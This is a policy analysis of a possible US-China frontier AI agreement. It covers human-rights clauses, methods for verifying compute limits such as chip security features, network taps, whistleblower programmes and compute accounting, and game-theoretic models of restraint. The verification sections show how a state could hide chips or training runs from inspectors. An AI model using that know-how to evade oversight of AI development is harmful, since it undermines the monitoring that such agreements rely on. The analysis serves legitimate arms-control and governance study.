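The main proposals for an agreement on frontier AI pay little attention to human rights. MIRI's draft treaty protects whistleblowers but has no general rights provision, and MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to compare safety tests without discussing shared norms. The calls for including human rights come mostly from UN officials, campaigners and an alliance of mainly democratic states. Some of them would be content with a phrase in the preamble, while others want people to be able to seek compensation, and objections to compensation may not apply to a phrase in the preamble.

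### Five forms of commitment

The forms below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. The model clauses are illustrations and do not come from any existing text.

1. A preamble reference names human rights among the agreement's purposes. It creates no duty, though lawyers may use it to interpret an unclear article. Illustration: "The parties recall that AI should serve people and that states have promised to respect human rights."
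2. A savings clause confirms that the agreement does not reduce the rights duties a state already has. Illustration: "Nothing in this agreement reduces any duty of a party under international human rights law."
3. A specific prohibition rules out one practice. Illustration: "No party shall use AI to identify peaceful protesters in order to punish them."
4. A reporting duty makes each government account for its conduct at review conferences. Illustration: "Each party shall report to every review conference on how its measures under this agreement affect privacy and free expression."
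5. A remedy gives the people affected a way to complain and obtain redress. Illustration: "Anyone whom a measure under this agreement harms may complain to an independent body with power to award compensation."

The order is approximate. A ban on something neither government does would demand less of them than honest reporting on something both do. A remedy also fits badly in a political commitment, because a person cannot easily claim compensation under a text that creates no legal duties.

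A savings clause would matter most in an ambitious agreement. A government bound by a treaty like MIRI's might claim that its duty to find hidden chips justified searching homes without a warrant, and the clause would rule out that argument. But it would preserve different duties for the United States and China, because they have ratified different treaties. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. China has ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, but the United States has not.

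### The case for inclusion

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, argued for rights-based regulation at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026 (United Nations, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, automatic transcript). He said that AI was already fuelling mass surveillance and bias, and that it could affect whether someone gets a job or credit, or has to return to a country where they could face torture. He argued that states need no new principles to address these harms because human rights law already binds them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had also recommended anchoring AI governance in human rights law in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

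Not all of these harms belong in a deal between Washington and Beijing. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, told the same session that almost one in four of the women activists and journalists her agency surveyed had experienced AI-assisted online violence. Much of this abuse presumably comes from private users with ordinary tools, so domestic law can address it better than a pact on frontier AI. State surveillance and censorship are more relevant to such a pact, because the governments that would sign it carry them out.

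The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, timed its call for AI governance based on human rights law to coincide with the Geneva meeting, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The coalition's statement lists unlawful surveillance and censorship among the dangers, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. In *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, Anzabi (2026) writes that generative AI filters and produces much of the information people see, so rules for it affect what people can say and learn.

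Her point applies even to an agreement that covers only testing. China's rules already require generative AI output to uphold "core socialist values". If the two governments endorsed testing before release without saying what the tests were for, Beijing could present political screening as part of an agreed safety practice.

Supporters of inclusion fear that a security deal could enable repression. Suppose both governments promised to prevent the "misuse" of AI without defining the word. One of them might count a banned newspaper's use of a translation model as misuse and ask the other for the names of the people who used it. The agreement would not authorise this, since omitting human rights from it does not cancel existing duties. But it would make the request look legitimate, and an official in the other government might find it awkward to refuse.

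An agreement could also concentrate power. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A treaty that let these two governments decide who may train a large model would leave everyone else dependent on their restraint. Human rights provisions would not redistribute the chips, but a reporting duty or a remedy would at least make the two governments answer for how they used their position.

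Supporters also argue that democracies may need rights text to win approval at home. A treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, and senators who object to Chinese surveillance might refuse a deal that ignored it. This argument has two weaknesses. The Senate has never approved the convention on discrimination against women, so rights text can lose votes as well as gain them. And a political commitment, the only kind the United States and China have made on AI so far, does not need Senate approval.

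### The case against

The oldest objection is that a state's treatment of its own people is its own affair. The UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and China applies a broad version of this principle to AI. Rights advocates reply that governments made human rights an international matter when they signed treaties on them. The advocates have the better legal argument, at least where a state has ratified the relevant treaty. But China may still reject a deal that contains a new human rights clause, because no rule obliges it to accept one.

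Negotiating time is also short. The first round of the AI dialogue shared its time with trade talks, and the two sides have yet to define an incident. Spending an hour on facial recognition in Xinjiang would leave less time for that and might sour the discussion. Türk rejects the idea that protecting rights and making progress conflict. He told the United Nations session that people trust medicines and aircraft because of safety standards. His comparison works for a national regulator, which can examine safety and rights together, but two suspicious delegations would still have limited time to talk.

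Rights language may also lead some states to refuse to sign an agreement, which would be serious if China or the United States were among them. The record of past AI texts can show how often this has happened. The risk probably depends on the form of the commitment, because a government that would refuse to sign an agreement containing a remedy for rights violations might accept a mention of rights in the preamble.

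Critics also object that states would sign rights promises they do not intend to keep. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI complained that compliance with existing AI principles often depends on goodwill and that practice contradicts the rhetoric. If a government openly ignores the rights article, its partner may doubt that it will honor the article on incident reports. Supporters answer that an insincere promise can still be useful, because citizens can quote it back to the government that made it. They usually cite the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights language as part of a security bargain with the West.

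### A separate track

States could avoid the dispute by keeping human rights out of the security agreement and dealing with them in another agreement or forum. Diplomats could then argue about surveillance without stopping specialists from comparing tests for biological weapons.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, comes closest to being such a track. It is open to all 193 member states, and its four themes include human rights and human oversight. But it is fragile. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part only at working level and that the General Assembly has mandated just one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure)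 first. Most other groups put safety first and also ranked transparency, accountability and human oversight highly.

Negotiating human rights on a separate track prevents governments from trading concessions on rights for concessions on security. A government that badly wants a channel for communicating about AI incidents may accept a rights clause to get it, but it gains nothing by making the same concession in a forum devoted to rights. As a compromise, the security agreement could include a savings clause and leave prohibitions, reports and remedies to the rights track. The clause would take little time to negotiate, and it would stop either government from using the security agreement as a reason not to comply with the rights agreement.

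### China's emphasis on development and sovereignty

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the country's basic statement on AI governance. It endorses respect for "the rights and interests of humanity", personal privacy, and non-discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. It also lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but it does not use the phrase "human rights". Within days, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document, so Beijing meant it as a proposal to the world.

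The clearest rights in the Initiative belong to states. It calls for every country, whatever its size or social system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which fits its complaints about American chip controls. It also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in another country's internal affairs, social system or social order. Many people would welcome a ban on foreign disinformation, but a government could apply the same words to an American chatbot that answered a Chinese student's questions about the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

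The privacy passage has a similar gap. China opposes the "illegal collection and use of personal information", so the protection depends on what the law allows. Police surveillance that is legal under domestic law would not break the promise.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has thirteen points, most of them about infrastructure, data, industry and help for poorer countries. It repeats the commitments on privacy and discrimination and adds the "digital and intelligent rights and interests of women and children". It also omits the words "human rights", but it includes them indirectly by calling on governments to fulfil their commitments under the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text that includes human rights commitments. A negotiator seeking wording Beijing could accept might start there, although the plan's own account of the Compact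 stresses the digital divide, national sovereignty and differences in development.

Chinese officials have long treated development as a human right, and as the one on which others depend, since a person without food or schooling can make little use of a free press. On this view, giving a poor country cheap access to AI is itself a contribution to human rights. In July 2026 the Chinese government published a further plan covering eight areas, including access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Widening access to AI also suits Chinese companies that want foreign customers. The policy appeals to many governments, as the submissions in Geneva showed, but it does not help people whose own governments use AI to silence them.

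Li Yan (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, gives a scholarly version of the case in the journal *Global AI Innovative Governance*. Li sees a tension between ethical consensus and cultural diversity and recommends starting where governments have most in common, so that small acts of cooperation lead to larger institutions. This method would postpone most rights commitments, perhaps indefinitely, because the two powers have least in common on rights.

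### The American position before and after 2025

Under Joe Biden, the United States wrote individual freedoms into several of its AI policies. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the government-funded Sandia National Laboratories, describes three. A 2023 executive order set national principles for safe and trustworthy AI. A declaration on military AI committed the 55 countries that endorsed it to uphold international law and prioritize human oversight. An October 2024 national security memorandum directed agencies to use AI while protecting liberties and privacy.

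These texts bound American agencies or were promises among willing states. Biden's direct talks with Xi Jinping in November 2024 produced a sentence about nuclear weapons that did not mention rights. His administration evidently did not make rights language a condition for agreeing with China on AI.

Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and replaced the national security memorandum in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the new memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that refused to let its model track American citizens could therefore lose business.

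The Trump administration rejects common international rules for AI. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN in September 2025, in a speech quoted by Axios (2025). The United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Kratsios has also dismissed existential risk and social equity as ideological fixations, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of the Freedom Online Coalition, which it had helped found.

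The administration still talks about liberty. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said it wanted a national law to protect children and prevent censorship. He also warned that rules made in the name of safety could increase the danger of "tyrannical control". Rights advocates share that fear, but they want any agreement to limit governments, whereas Kratsios wants no global agreement. He told other countries not to join efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed self-determination. By that standard, mentioning human rights in an agreement's preamble would be pointless, and including a remedy for violations would intrude on self-determination.

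The United States and China now both defend national sovereignty over AI. They still disagree about the UN's role. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, while the United States wants to keep the UN out of it. If the United States asked for a human rights commitment, a ban on AI censorship would fit its rhetoric best, but this is also one of the clauses China would find hardest to accept.

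### Russia's position

Russia mentions human rights more openly than China does. Its national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in 2019, lists the protection of human rights and liberties among its basic principles and specifically mentions the right to work. The strategy governs domestic policy and gives other states no say in how Russia applies it.

Russia has put sovereignty first in international negotiations. In September 2024 it proposed adding a paragraph against UN intervention in domestic matters to the UN's Pact for the Future, whose annexes include the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment. Russia also belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, in which China is a leading member. Li Yan writes that both groups oppose technological hegemony and bloc confrontation in AI and pay attention to the concerns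 of developing countries.

Russia would therefore probably tolerate a reference to human rights in the preamble, or a savings clause that also mentioned sovereignty, but resist requirements for reports or remedies. Its views could soon matter more. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he was looking forward to a three-way summit with Xi and Putin later that day, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

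### Whether human control is a rights commitment

China and the United States both accept some version of human control over AI. China included it in the 2023 Initiative. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi said in September 2026 that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. He repeated the call in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The American commitment is narrower, covering military decisions, and rests on Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding.

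There is a serious argument that human oversight of AI already protects rights. If a machine selects a target or refuses an asylum claim by itself, the person harmed may find that nobody is responsible. Türk told the United Nations session that real oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to change a system's decision or stop the system. Such a person can notice that a target is a school, and a court can later ask why they approved the strike. In war, the right to life may depend on whether someone had time to check the target. The UN dialogue also groups human oversight and human rights under one theme.

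The opposing argument begins with what the two governments have promised. In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists human control alongside the explainability and predictability of AI, in a passage on testing. There it is a technical property, meaning that the system does what its operators want, and the passage doesn't limit what they may want. A police officer who uses AI to find everyone who attended a vigil, and then arrests them, has the system under control and might even meet all of Türk's conditions.

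Bessent told CNBC that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the promise to involve humans in military decisions, Reuters reported. He was describing a rule that both governments could accept without giving up an advantage, and he did not mention the people the weapons might be used on.

The second argument is stronger for the texts as they stand. Human control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for a violation of rights, but it doesn't define a violation or give anyone a right to complain. It would become a rights commitment if the governments limited what the human may order, such as by banning the targeting of civilians or the tracking of peaceful critics. At present, if a Chinese or American commander let software choose a target on its own, the other government could protest that this broke the Shenzhen understanding, but the family of the person killed could not.

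## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A government that limits its own AI will want to know whether its rival is doing the same, but the rival will not want foreign inspectors reading its code. Governments could start visiting data centres and questioning staff almost at once, but these methods either let inspectors see a good deal or depend on people telling the truth. Methods that would let inspectors learn little more than whether a state is complying still need years of engineering.

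### What inspectors would have to find out

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists many claims that one government might want another to prove, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a finished model and the amount of computing power involved. How many of these matter depends on the rule being checked.

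To check a training limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and whether any group of them had exceeded the limit, but not what the model was for. A cap on the number of chips a country may own would be even simpler to check, because inspectors would only have to look for undeclared clusters.

Deployment rules require more inspection. Suppose a company may not release a model to the public until tests show that it gives no serious help with biological weapons. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tests were genuine, that the model the public is using is the one that passed, and that no untested model is running at large scale elsewhere. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of research, they would also have to know what scientists are working on before a model exists to examine.

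Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for such checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields ranging from computer security to international relations. The paper had not yet gone through formal peer review. Its starting point comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Companies and cloud providers would declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check four things:

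1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work complied with the rule.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. No large cluster is missing from the declarations.

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these four checks, so strengthening the other three would not help much. The plan covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. That spares small firms and private computers, but it also leaves out anything dangerous that a few chips can do.

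### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each a largely separate way of making all four checks. Three rely mainly on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | Evidence | Who gathers it | Protection for secrets | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, data and models a chip runs | Approved software on the chip, which sends inspectors signed results | Encryption; only a test result leaves the chip | Early versions exist, but a state could probably get round them |
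| Network taps | A random sample of the data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted | No internet connection and strict limits on what leaves the site | Needs new methods of analysis; the strongest version needs new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signs of activity | Meters in the data centre, plus secure chips that repeat some of the work | Both sides guard the chips that repeat the work | Needs research, manufacture and installation |
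| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Inspectors, in private meetings with staff | Agreed limits on what staff may disclose | Close to ready |
| Interviews | Contradictions and slips in employees' answers | Inspectors | A narrow, agreed list of topics | Close to ready |
| National intelligence | Whatever human sources, intercepted messages or hacking can reveal | Each government's own agencies | No agreed protection | Already in use |

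The chip-based layer builds on features that manufacturers already offer. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved system software, which could then keep a signed record of what the chip runs. Confidential Computing lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have already read. The hardware runs the program, keeps each party's data hidden from the other and signs the result. An American inspector could use this to test a Chinese model without seeing its weights (the numbers set by training), and the Chinese company would not see the test questions.

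Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions, so the United States and China each have a supplier. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But the partners in that pilot were all willing, and a hostile government would try much harder to cheat.

Network taps would sit on the connections inside a data centre. A link between servers can carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second, so a tap could keep only a sample. Secure chips would compare the sample with the company's account of its work. When Baker and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the program its owner had declared.

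A sensor such as a power meter can show that a chip is busy but not what it is computing, so inspectors would also repeat some of the computation. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, rerun the training from the first, and check whether the result roughly matched the second.

The two sides would run the checks in a "trusted cluster". The inspecting side would supply and guard the chips, while the inspected side would watch the operators and control what left the building. A large model can take up terabytes, far too much to smuggle out in a yes-or-no answer.

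The layers that rely on people work because large groups struggle to keep secrets. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that inspectors control. Each employee would read the company's declarations about their own work and could privately report any that were false. If every visit lasted the same amount of time, the employer could not tell who had talked. Interviews might expose a violation even if nobody wanted to report it, because employees who lied would have to keep their accounts consistent with one another.

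A government could respond to whistleblower programmes by giving forbidden work to a small group of people it trusts. Automation would make this easier, because a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer potential informants. Engineers would also take a greater risk by talking in a country that jails critics, so China may learn more about the United States from these programmes than the United States learns about China.

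Governments can gather intelligence without the other side's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that relies on spying may be unable to show others its evidence without exposing its sources.

The layers also protect each other, because a government needs engineers to tamper with a chip or a sensor, and any of them might report it.

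### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

Inspectors could begin by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Later, new chips could report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the response times would show roughly how far away each chip was. This would reveal less than a visit, but it would work only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

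Both methods could miss chips that a government hid before the count or smuggled in afterwards. Suppose, for example, that a treaty bans training above 10²⁶ FLOP and a government hides 10,000 chips. That is less than 1 per cent of the H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2024, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that speed because it spends part of its time waiting for data.

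- The cluster performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- It needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds to reach the limit, or about 289 days.

With ten times as many chips, or a limit ten times lower, the cluster would get there in a tenth of the time.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
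| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in four years. The 10,000 hidden chips could then train it in three and a half days instead of 289. Inspectors who came every 90 days would have three chances to interrupt the longer run, but they would probably miss the shorter one.

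Declared chips need a different calculation, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The owner has to show that declared work explains nearly all the hours for which the chips were running:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. If 10,000 declared chips of the same kind run for 60 days, they provide 14.4 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, a declared training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 6.9 million of those hours. The owner must account for the other 7.5 million, which would be enough for a second run of the same size.

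The calculation is only as accurate as the figure for utilisation, which can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. If inspectors assume 40 per cent and the company actually reaches 50, the declared run takes only 5.6 million hours, leaving the company 1.4 million hours that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could assume 50 per cent to be safe, but then an honest company that managed only 30 would have 3.7 million hours it could not explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask questions about such gaps, then look more closely, and in extreme cases demand a temporary shutdown.

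If a large country declared a million chips and inspectors could account for the chips' work to within 1 per cent, they would still be unsure about the equivalent of 10,000 chips, as many as in the hidden cluster.

Scher and Thiergart see promise in a physical restriction that would avoid some of these calculations. Data centres could arrange chips in groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the data that groups must exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

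### Why research is harder to check

A ban on research would be much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines this problem, using MIRI's draft treaty as its main example, but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid.

AI innovations often take little computing power to develop. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight chips as fast as those in the worked example would do that much computing in under four days. MIRI's draft would require registration only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, so researchers could do much of this work on equipment that inspectors would not have to count. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find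 every cluster of that size.

It is also harder to keep research secret from inspectors while they check it. An answer too short to contain a model that fills terabytes might still leak an algorithm, which may fit into a few kilobytes. To decide whether a training method is new, someone or something has to examine the method itself, which may be the company's most valuable secret.

Some features of AI research help inspectors. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips to test its ideas at scale, and larger numbers of chips are easier to notice. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to monitor. He also expects criminal penalties to scare off most researchers and investors, and guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its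 earlier level. He calls that figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government running the secret project itself.

If AI systems take over most research, there may be fewer people to watch. Copies of a program are harder to find than scientists, and some would run on ordinary computers. But governments could monitor AI systems in ways it would be unacceptable to monitor people.

Scher lists 28 possible measures for checking compliance. He trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to detect secret projects. Both have precedents. American financial regulators have paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly permitted states to monitor each other with their own technical means.

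He prefers automated code review for companies that have declared themselves. Another program could inspect large training runs for previously unknown methods. It might catch a secret laboratory that developed a method on its own chips and then borrowed a large, monitored cluster to use it.

Other measures would be more intrusive. Inspectors could work inside companies full-time, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. They could also search homes and files under international warrants, install monitoring software on researchers' computers or have a program read what people ask AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, though no member has ever used it.

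Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression. A program that reads every prompt for signs of forbidden research could just as easily look for dissent. Scher still suggests funding research into lie detection, while Baker and colleagues advise against it because the technology is so easy to abuse. Human rights provisions would therefore have a practical use in an agreement that restricted research, such as limiting what a government may do with the data it collects for inspectors.

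### The sceptics' objections

Sceptics doubt that inspectors could find a data centre that a government was determined to hide. It might be underground or in a building that looks like something else, which would make it hard to identify by satellite. Baker and colleagues reply that secrecy requires extra money and people, and that inspectors could also look for hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory. This reply is fairly convincing for a cluster of 100,000 chips but much weaker for a few hundred, and Scher still considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

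Baker and colleagues largely agree with the sceptics about efficient algorithms. They think governments probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely as chips improve and training takes less compute. But they also think checks on the largest projects would give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. That is a reasonable aim for an agreement on testing. MIRI's plan would also need the research limits, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

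Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to trust a report from a chip that the other side designed, made or operates. Chip security features have a poor record even without a hostile state involved. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

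One proposal is to put the monitoring in separate devices rather than in the chips themselves. Both sides could agree on a simple, public design, watch the devices being made and take a random sample apart. The devices would be easier to trust than the chips, but precise measurement might require one for every chip, which would mean making millions.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says a government might accept checks on road traffic patterns that would be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. In *AI Verification*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose such secrets.

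The argument is strongest where a fixed test gives a yes-or-no answer, but governments would have to choose the test in advance. If inspectors then wanted to investigate something odd, they would need more information, and each answer would reveal a little more about the model. Checking how a model behaves in use raises a separate privacy problem, because it means storing some of the questions people ask. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own records and hand them over only when inspectors asked.

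The location of chips is less sensitive than what they are used for. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so it is at least conceivable that the United States and China would exchange lists of data centres.

### What governments could check today

If the two governments agreed, inspectors could start using existing tools to count chips and interview staff. The governments could also set up whistleblower programmes, and intelligence agencies would carry on as they do now. These methods might be good enough to verify a cap on very large clusters or a ban on the largest training runs. They would offer much less assurance about medium-sized runs or how a company used its declared chips.

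Methods for checking computations without revealing their contents are further from ready. Baker and colleagues describe each method's readiness in words, without estimating how many years it would take. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of add-on device in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. The device is a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, in a casing that may destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. Most of the other methods they considered would need years of research first.

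Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more hopeful. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions but still concluded that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements. They thought checks on AI development and use in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

The effort had hardly begun when these estimates appeared. Baker and colleagues report that research on the add-on devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that another $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, was expected for this and related hardware. In June 2026, Scher still listed checks on how chips are used among the measures that need significant research first.

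This equipment would do little to help check compliance with the existing understandings between the United States and China. Each side can see whether the other attends the AI dialogue, and once the incident channel exists, either can test it with a call. But when no incidents are reported, neither side can tell whether nothing has happened or the other government has failed to report an accident. Outsiders may notice an accident that crosses borders, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but one that stays inside a laboratory would probably come to light only through an informant or a spy.

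The promises about human control are even harder to check. The six layers cover work on thousands of chips, but software that selects a target may need only a few. A perfect record of what the software computed would still not show whether an officer had considered its advice or simply pressed a button. Intelligence agencies might find some evidence of normal practice by obtaining a military manual or finding an officer willing to talk, but neither government could use that evidence to prove to the other that a person had made a particular decision.

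Bessent has discussed a promise to test models before release, though the two governments have not made one. Such a promise would be easier to verify, because American experts can download most Chinese models and repeat the tests themselves. Chinese experts could not do the same with a closed American model unless its developer gave them access, which Anthropic refused to do for Mythos. Repeating the tests would show how a model behaves after release, but not whether the company had tested it beforehand.

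Inspectors could verify some rights commitments in the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest that a rule for widely used models might promote norms such as individual rights, for example by covering the data used to adjust a model or the filters on what users may ask. If two governments banned political censorship by chatbots, inspectors could ask the chatbots politically sensitive questions and examine the filters. A ban on using AI to track protesters would be much harder to check, because a police force might need only a few chips and would have no reason to declare them.

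## When rivalry keeps states out of an agreement

Two governments can both prefer a joint limit on AI to an open race and still fail to agree on one, even if inspectors have the tools to check compliance. A simple game shows how. Each of two rivals decides whether to restrain its AI programme or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for one rival, and the other faces the same values.

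| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 5 | 2 |

If its rival shows restraint, a government gets 5 by racing and 4 by showing restraint too. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Each government therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

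### How detection and secrecy change the game

Suppose the two governments promise to restrain, and each has a probability d of catching the other's cheating before it produces a lead. Discovery makes both sides race, so a cheat who is found out gets 2. A cheat who escapes notice gets 5. On average, cheating pays:

2d + 5(1 − d) = 5 − 3d

Keeping the promise is worth 4, and cheating is worth 5 − 3d, where d is the chance of discovery. Restraint therefore holds if 4 ≥ 5 − 3d, or d ≥ 1/3. A fairly low chance of discovery is enough because a state that cheats gains only 1 if undetected and loses 2 if caught.

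Inspections make cheating more likely to be discovered, but they also expose secrets. Suppose this exposure lowers an honest state's payoff by 1, to 3, while a cheat avoids the loss by keeping inspectors away from its sensitive sites. Restraint then requires 3 ≥ 5 − 3d, so the chance of detection, d, must be at least 2/3. For any loss c, d must be at least (1 + c)/3. If c is greater than 2, the agreement fails even when detection is certain, because an honest state would be better off in an open race.

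Closer inspection usually raises both d and c, so an agreement may need inspectors who see much but not everything. The figures below are again only illustrative.

| Inspection | Chance of detection | Cost in secrets | Chance needed | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | No |
| Limited visits | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Access to everything | 0.95 | 2.5 | More than 1 | No |

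If racing alone pays only 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds, a government that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, since mutual restraint pays 4. Its remaining fear is that the rival will race. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, restraint pays 4p on average and racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice if p is above 2/3, even without inspections.

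MIRI's researchers believe that the real contest resembles this second game, known as a stag hunt. But to join an agreement, a government that shared their view would also need to think that its rival shared it. Exchanging evidence about the risk of losing control of AI could therefore help even if neither side learned anything new about the risk itself, because each would learn what the other feared.

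### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to open their bases and factories to a rival because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where to strike or how weak the state's other forces are. Fear of cheating is a common explanation for the scarcity of arms control, but they think it is incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by allowing such inspections.

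In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within a given period with probability λ, and everyone can see a success. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watching state notices it with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), which is 0.55 if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. The watching state rewards restraint with better terms in the two states' other disputes, and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, restraint can hold if:

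[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off a state that cheats would be with the new weapons than under punishment.

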